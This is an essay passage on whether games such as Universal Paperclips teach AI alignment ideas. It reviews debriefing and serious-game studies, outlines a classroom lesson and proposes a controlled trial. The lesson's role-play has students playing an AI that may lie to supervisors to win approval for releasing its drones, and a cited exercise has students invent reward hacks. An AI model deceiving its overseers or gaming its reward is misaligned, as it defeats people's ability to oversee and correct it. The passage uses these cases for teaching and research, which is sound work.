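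Most of the research on debriefing comes from fields such as medicine, aviation and the army. In 2013, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined the results of many studies and found that debriefing improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person or team with a debriefing would do better than about 75% of those without one. *Debriefs*, a review of research on teams, cites this work for a 25% gain in effectiveness, which probably refers to the rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile, not a 25% increase in scores.

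Results vary considerably around the average. An evidence summary from the Australian Catholic University rates two meta-analyses of debriefing, of 31 and 61 studies. It concludes that debriefing helps healthcare workers perform better, but notes that the 31 studies in the smaller one had widely differing results and were of mixed quality.

A trial with a screen-based simulation is closer to playing an idle game alone. In *Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning*, participants practised reviving newborn babies on a computer, and only some received a computer debriefing afterwards. The two groups started with similar scores for non-technical skills. The debriefed group scored higher in the next session (*p* = 0.02) and in the one after that, although the later difference could more easily have been chance (*p* = 0.08). The debriefed group also gained more knowledge.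 A game might therefore teach more if it ended with good questions, even without a teacher present.

These studies mostly measure how well people do a job they have practised. A teacher who assigns *Universal Paperclips* wants students to reason better about AI systems that look nothing like the game, and a debriefing that helps a medical team may not help with that. Avin and colleagues report that most Intelligence Rising players wanted to play again, which shows that they enjoyed it. CSER says that facilitators survey participants before and after the game, but gives no results.

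### A 90-minute lesson with Universal Paperclips

A teacher can borrow much of this for a class that plays *Universal Paperclips*. The first stage takes a relaxed player three to five hours, so the class can't finish it in one lesson. The teacher should play it beforehand and stop when the HypnoDrones are ready but not released. No trial has tested the plan below.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
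| 0–10 | Students write down their predictions |
| 10–35 | Pairs play from the beginning |
| 35–45 | The class looks at the teacher's saved game |
| 45–65 | Students decide whether to allow the release |
| 65–75 | The teacher releases the drones, and students check their predictions |
| 75–90 | Students name three false assumptions |

The teacher explains that an AI has one goal, to make as many paperclips as possible, and that human supervisors control how much computing power it gets. Each student then writes down predictions in answer to three questions. What will the AI want besides wire? How long will it need people? What would make its supervisors stop it? Students should keep their answers, because people who know how a story ended easily believe they saw it coming.

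During play, one student in each pair uses the mouse while the other writes down every purchase and the reason for it. The teacher should accept "it lit up" as an honest reason. The list will show which purchases the pair planned and which they made out of habit. Reaching 2,000 clips takes about ten minutes, so most pairs should have time to earn some Trust and choose between processors and memory.

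The teacher shows the later screen from the saved game and hands out a list of how the AI earned its 100 points of Trust. More than half came from four good works, including a cure for cancer, and ten came from gifts of money. Students can check whether any reasons on their own lists would also explain these purchases.

Medical trainers usually wait until a scenario is over to discuss it. Many fear that interrupting a scenario would make the simulation less realistic and harm learning, according to *Effects of post-scenario debriefing versus stop-and-go debriefing in medical simulation training* (Schober, Kistemaker and colleagues, 2019). A pause is less of a problem in this game because the factory keeps running by itself and the drones wait for a click. Pausing also lets students discuss the decision before they know the result.

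Half the class now plays the supervisors, and the other half plays the AI. The supervisors receive a card listing the number of clips, the cures, the gifts and the game's description of the drones as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". The AI side gets the full list of projects, including hypnotizing the public. The supervisors may ask three questions before they vote on releasing the drones. The AI side may give any answer that would lead to more clips, including a false one.

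After the vote, the two halves compare what they knew, and the teacher asks:

- Who could have stopped the machine, and when did they lose the chance?
- What could they see at the time?
- What would they have needed to see in order to refuse?
- What would they have given up by refusing?

Students may think only of the supervisors at first. But customers could have stopped buying clips before the AI hypnotised them, and the biggest rival could have competed with the AI before being bought out. The last question matters because a supervisor who had refused Trust early on might never have got the cure for cancer. If there is time, the teacher can ask the same questions about the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

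The teacher clicks the release button, and the class watches money and public demand disappear from the game. Students then mark what they got wrong in their predictions. A student who expected the supervisors to step in has made a reasonable prediction about people, and the teacher should ask why the game's supervisors didn't.

**Three false assumptions.** Each student names three of the game's assumptions that are false or unproven. For each, they write what a player might wrongly conclude from it and what evidence would help settle the matter. What it takes to cure baldness in the game would be a weak answer, because it misleads nobody. A stronger one is that the supervisors never refuse a request, which could persuade a player that people are bound to lose control. The student could then cite the pauses of 2026 as evidence that developers sometimes stop.

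The teacher should give equal credit to a student who argues that the whole story is unlikely and a student who finds it frightening, if both can say which of the game's rules they are relying on.

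## What evidence is there that players learn?

Students who complete the lesson on *Universal Paperclips* may write thoughtful answers, but the teacher can't tell how much of the thinking came from the game. That would take a controlled study comparing players with similar people who did something else. Nobody appears to have published such a study of how *Universal Paperclips*, or any other game about alignment, affects players' understanding, attitudes or behaviour. Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, but these show only what players did and can't establish what they learned.

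The closest published work is a classroom exercise on reward hacking that Mediavilla Southwood, Pons Echevarria and colleagues ran with data science students at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya. One side played a household robot and looked for ways to earn its reward without cleaning the dishes properly. The other side played the robot's developers and rewrote the reward to block each trick.

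Six groups played and came up with few ideas in total. Most proposed hiding the dirt by stacking the dishes, turning them over or painting them. They found it harder to invent other kinds of reward hacking, such as dirtying clean dishes to earn points for washing them again. Mediavilla Southwood and colleagues conclude that hiding the problem is the easiest kind of reward hacking to understand. They report no test before or after the game and no comparison group, so the students may have understood this kind before they played.

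### What people took from Universal Paperclips

Some reviewers took *Universal Paperclips* as a warning about AI. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* uses the game to introduce Bostrom's argument. Vice's *This Game About Paperclips Will Make You Ponder the Apocalypse* explains that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could still threaten people, because human bodies and paperclips are both made of matter. The Vice reviewer also calls the game a gag and isn't sure whether the joke is on AI researchers or on humanity.

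Others thought the game was about capitalism. Pacific Standard's *Clicker Games, Capitalism, and the End of Work* calls corporations "real-life paperclip machines" that pursue profit whatever happens to everyone else. Its critic thinks Bostrom hardly needed to imagine a superintelligence, and that clicker games describe life now, not life under AI. Players who read the game this way may still learn something relevant to alignment. A player who sees that a company can pursue profit at the expense of what people want has understood the danger of a proxy and applied that idea to a case the game doesn't mention.

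A third group wrote mostly about compulsion. The longer review in Vice explains why an AI might seek resources, but ends by comparing extreme optimisation to addiction and warning readers to notice when a goal drifts from what they want. A writer quoted in 50 Years of Text Games doubted that a game could criticise manipulative mechanics while using them.

Some players may not think about AI at all. In *How Idle Are Idle Games?*, a post for a university course, des (2021) describes playing as "the tycoon of a paperclip company" and enjoying the stock market because the money was fake. Neither the post nor the three comments below it mention AI. The post was about whether idle games are really idle, so des may have thought about AI and left it out. But it describes only the business side of the game, and a player who stops there never sees the HypnoDrones.

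50 Years of Text Games treats this range of opinions as a sign that Lantz succeeded in making "playable philosophy". The range does suggest that the game makes some people think. But a teacher who wants students to understand instrumental convergence needs to know how many of them would reach that idea by playing, and reviews can't show that.

Reviewers are also unusual players. They write for a living or because the game impressed them, and many of them quote Bostrom's essay, so they may have understood the argument from the essay and then recognised it in the game. Even many sincere testimonials would not show that most players learn the argument. The game has two million players, and if only one in a hundred had learned the argument from playing, that would still be 20,000 people who could write one.

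### Do idle players notice the theme?

A study of another idle game, *AdVenture Capitalist* (2014), suggests that players can spend a long time with a theme and seldom discuss it. The publisher advertises the game as the "world's greatest capitalism simulator". Players start with a lemonade stand and work up to oil companies. They hire managers to run the businesses, and the money then grows even when the app is closed.

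*The End of Capitalism* (Ruffino, 2019) examined what players of a game with no ending wrote on the publisher's forum between 2014 and 2018. Some players chose their own finishing point, and others pretended to have finished. Occasionally, a player's frustration at never finishing turned into criticism of capitalism and its failed promises. Ruffino calls such responses exceptional and sporadic, even though the game's subject is in its title.

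His study can't show what share of players thought about capitalism, because he looked for unusual posts, and people who visit a publisher's forum for advice may discuss politics elsewhere. *Universal Paperclips* also gives players more reason to look beyond the number, because it has an ending and a story that changes. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that players will think about a theme just because they have been looking at it for weeks.

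### Learning from a climate negotiation

Platz and Juettler, who studied 293 upper-secondary students, describe game-based learning as more effective than traditional methods for building knowledge, but say it is unclear which parts of a game improve motivation and attitudes. Most of the games behind the conclusion about knowledge teach a school subject with agreed answers, which alignment doesn't have.

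*World Climate* is a closer comparison because it also concerns a global risk. Players represent countries or blocs at United Nations climate talks and negotiate how much to cut emissions. The facilitator enters their pledges into C-ROADS, a climate model, to show how much the world would warm. A session lasts 1.5 to 3 hours.

*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed players before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. Of the 2,042 participants, 42% gave usable answers. The table gives the gains as effect sizes (*d*), measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.3 small and 0.5 medium.

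| What the survey measured | Gain (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Knowing that people cause climate change | 0.27 |
| Knowing its effects | 0.35 |
| Understanding how carbon dioxide builds up | 0.35 |
| Feeling that the problem is urgent | 0.38 |
| Feeling hopeful | 0.20 |
| Intending to act | 0.28 |

The third row is the most relevant to alignment games because it measures understanding of how a system works. Carbon dioxide in the air keeps rising as long as people emit more than nature removes, though many people expect it to fall as soon as emissions do. For example, if people emit two units a year and nature removes one, cutting emissions to one and a half still adds half a unit every year. The share of players who understood this rose from 33% to 50%.

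Rooney-Varga and colleagues describe how players learn from a climate game that uses the C-ROADS model. Players' first pledges always fall short, and when the model shows carbon dioxide still rising, they ask why. The facilitator then compares the atmosphere to a bathtub that fills whenever water runs in faster than it drains. Players of *Universal Paperclips* also get surprises, such as money becoming worthless, but they have no facilitator to answer their questions. C-ROADS also closely matches the historical climate record, so a player who learns its rules learns something about the real climate. Designers of an alignment game can't check their rules in the same way, because there is no record of how superintelligent machines behave.

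The study had a large sample but no comparison group, and the lack of one matters more. People may do better on a second survey because they have thought about the questions since the first. *World Climate* seemed to help people with the lowest initial scores the most, and their sense of urgency rose by 0.86 standard deviations. Rooney-Varga and colleagues explain that people who already scored highly had little room to improve. But some of the low scorers may have answered carelessly the first time, in which case their scores would have risen without any teaching.

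*AI-based Verbal and Visual Scaffolding in a Serious Game* (2026) shows that a learning gain can be misleading without a comparison group. The researchers tested whether help from an AI character improved what players learned from a game. Players who received spoken help gained 0.52 standard deviations on a test of concepts, those who also received visual help gained 0.43, and the control group gained 0.42. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, so the researchers couldn't attribute the improvement to the AI character.

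### More suspicious or better at judging?

Even with a control group, researchers can mistake a change in attitude for learning. The best-documented example comes from *Bad News*, a browser game that, like *Universal Paperclips*, makes the player the source of the danger. In *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) describe how the player becomes a producer of fake news and masters six techniques, including impersonation and stirring up emotions. They compare the game to a vaccine because a weak dose of manipulation should help people resist it later.

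Several studies found that players rated fake news as less reliable after playing. They may have become better at telling fake stories from true ones, or they may have started doubting everything. The example below uses an invented player who judges ten fake stories and ten true ones before and after the game.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fake stories rejected | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| True stories accepted | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
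| Correct answers | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The player is no better at judging the news and has started rejecting more true stories, but a researcher who looked only at the fake stories would report a success.

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) measured the ability to tell true news from fake separately from the tendency to call everything false. They reanalysed five studies, containing 13 experiments, of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. The control groups played *Tetris* or did nothing. The ability to tell true from fake improved by 0.17 standard deviations among players of the two news games and by 0.09 in the control groups, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.61). The tendency to call everything false increased by 0.57 among the players and by 0.16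 in the control groups (*p* = 0.01).

In one of the studies, the extra suspicion had disappeared after nine weeks unless participants had taken repeated tests in between, so some of the lasting effect may have come from the tests themselves.

Researchers still dispute whether these games work. *Good News about Bad News*, a replication by supporters of the approach, reports that playing made people more confident, although confidence helps only if their judgments are good. In a more promising study, *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, including Roozenbeek and van der Linden, found that players got better at telling true from false when the game came with exercises that gave feedback on their answers. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a review that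 cites work from as late as 2026, treats the disagreement as unresolved.

### Could a game raise fear without understanding?

An alignment game could have the same effect as *Bad News*. Someone who finishes *Universal Paperclips* might become suspicious of every AI system, including harmless ones such as spelling checkers, without being able to say which systems have a reason to seek more power. This would look like a success in a survey whose only question was "How worried are you about AI?"

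There is some evidence that a game's atmosphere alone can shift players' attitudes. *Eternagram* (2024) describes a text adventure about climate change whose makers wanted to assess players' attitudes, not change them, but the attitudes moved towards those of the game's world. The makers call the effect limited, and players who were more concerned than others beforehand tended to stay that way, as did those who were less concerned. The misbehaving interface in Nick's *The Choice Before Us* could have the same effect.

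Raising concern is sometimes the whole purpose. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* argues that safe AGI depends on a mass movement, and reports a pilot study of 100 people in which short explainers made participants more concerned about AI and more supportive of regulating it. If Wilson is right about the danger, their concern is justified even if they can't explain the argument for it. But a teacher can't assume he is right, and students who have only become more frightened can't judge whether he is.

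Feelings may help people learn. In *World Climate*, players who came to feel more urgency or hope also became more willing to act and more eager to learn more, but gains in knowledge weren't linked to either change. A frightening game might therefore lead some players to read the essay it is based on. But the study doesn't show that the feelings caused the interest, and it measured intentions rather than actions. A teacher could check a month later whether students had read anything further.

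### Recent trials that teach about AI

Some researchers have started to test games about AI itself, mostly about bias in systems that generate text and pictures. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) describes a party game that ten groups of three people played online for an hour. Players answered open questions before and after the game, and the researchers scored each answer 1 for an accurate understanding, 0 for none and −1 for a mistaken one. This scoring would suit alignment games because a player who goes from knowing nothing to believing something false gets a lower score. But the study had 30 players and apparently no control group, so it can't show how much the game itself changed their understanding.

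*Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI* (2026) covers two games that young people played at a five-day summer workshop. For one game, the researchers showed players AI-generated pictures of doctors and nurses before play, and of executives and executive assistants afterwards. If the bias was easier to see in the second set, the players would seem to have learned something even if they hadn't. This happened with *Go Viral!*. Its players judged the news better a week later, but so did people who had played *Tetris*, apparently because the later headlines were easier.

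For the second workshop game, the researchers asked players whether they agreed that "Bias in AI is not harmful", and why. The "why" question is more useful, since two people can disagree with the statement for different reasons. Players answered the questionnaire before the group discussion, so their answers reflect the game rather than what other players said about it.

The largest recent trial tested interactive tutorials, which, like games, let people change settings and watch what happens. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned US adults to an interactive tutorial about AI, a text version with the same explanations, or no tutorial. They analysed results from 605 people across four topics, including fairness and large language models. Participants had to identify what had gone wrong in a realistic case and choose a remedy.

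Zhao and colleagues conclude that the interactive tutorials work, since people who used them improved on most topics. On one topic, how datasets reflect their makers' views, the average score rose from 53% to 67% with the interactive tutorial, but it also rose from 46% to 58% with no tutorial. Across all four topics, after adjusting for earlier scores, the interactive group did not do significantly better than the text group (*p* = 0.64) or the group without a tutorial (*p* = 0.13).

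The interactive group did better on transfer, which means applying what was learned in one setting to reason correctly in another. On questions about topics their tutorial hadn't covered, they did better than people who had no tutorial (*p* = 0.001) but not better than people who had read the text (*p* = 0.19), which gives little reason to think that the interactive format works better than reading. The gain on uncovered topics is a little odd, because a tutorial should help most with its own topic. It may mean that any careful introduction to AI improves people's reasoning about it.

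Most links between how much people interacted and how much they improved were weak, although a few were moderate. Some scores on large language models, the topic closest to alignment, fell in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models may be harder to understand by experimenting because their behaviour depends partly on chance. They didn't test anyone again later, so nobody knows how long the improvements lasted.

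### A trial that could settle it

A good trial would randomly assign people who had never played *Universal Paperclips* to one of three activities, each lasting an hour:

- an edited *Universal Paperclips* that reaches the release of the HypnoDrones within the hour
- an essay that explains instrumental convergence, proxies and oversight, with examples
- *Cookie Clicker*

The browser game would need editing because its first stage normally takes several hours. This should be feasible, since the game uses plain JavaScript that anyone can read. The essay would have to be new, because an hour's reading is roughly 12,000 words. It should cover only ideas that the game is meant to convey.

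*Cookie Clicker* is a demanding comparison because its players also learn to build capacity before pursuing a goal. They might do well on questions about resources without reading anything about AI. If *Universal Paperclips* players did even better, the likely reason would be the game's story about a machine and its supervisors. A fourth group could play *Tetris* to test whether idle games in general teach players anything about why agents want resources.

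A test of what players have learned should use examples other than paperclips. It could describe 20 AI systems and ask whether each would achieve its goal better by gaining a particular resource or avoiding shutdown. The answer should be yes for half of them, so that someone who sees danger in every case, or in none, would get only ten right. For example, an AI that has to cut a hospital's waiting times as far as possible could do more if it controlled the staff rota. An AI that has to sort 200 photographs, and can finish in a minute on its current computer, would gain nothing from a second one.

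These questions ask what would help an AI reach its goal, so people who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on the answers. Participants should also explain some of their answers, and markers who don't know each participant's group could score the explanations from −1 to 1. Other questions should test for false lessons, such as the belief that a more carefully worded order would solve the alignment problem. The researchers should measure worry about AI separately. Before any question mentions AI, they should ask each player what the game was about.

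Everyone should take a test a month after the activity, but only half of each group should also take one right after it. If everyone took both tests, the first could itself help them remember the lesson, as may have happened with *Bad News*. The researchers would need two sets of questions and should vary which set comes first, so that higher scores on an easier set aren't mistaken for progress.

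A comparison between two groups needs roughly 175 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the knowledge gains in *World Climate*. Since only half of each group would take the immediate test, the trial would need 350 people per group, or 1,050 across the three groups. If a quarter of them dropped out during the month, about 262 per group would remain for the later test. The researchers should also try to test people who gave up on the game or the essay. If they tested only those who finished, an activity could look effective because everyone who found it confusing had quit.

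| Result a month later | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Paperclips players and essay readers do equally well, and better than *Cookie Clicker* players | The game teaches the ideas about as well as reading does |
| Only the essay readers do better | Players need someone to explain what the rules mean |
| Paperclips players worry more but judge the cases no better | The game raises fear without understanding |
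| All three groups score the same | Neither teaches much that lasts, or the test is too easy or too hard |

The trial would leave out one advantage of games, which is that people choose to play them. Suppose the essay teaches 40% of its readers and the game only 20% of its players. If 100 people choose to finish the essay and 500 choose to finish the game, the essay teaches 40 people and the game teaches 100. The researchers could measure this by offering both to another group, without paying them to finish either, and recording which one they complete.
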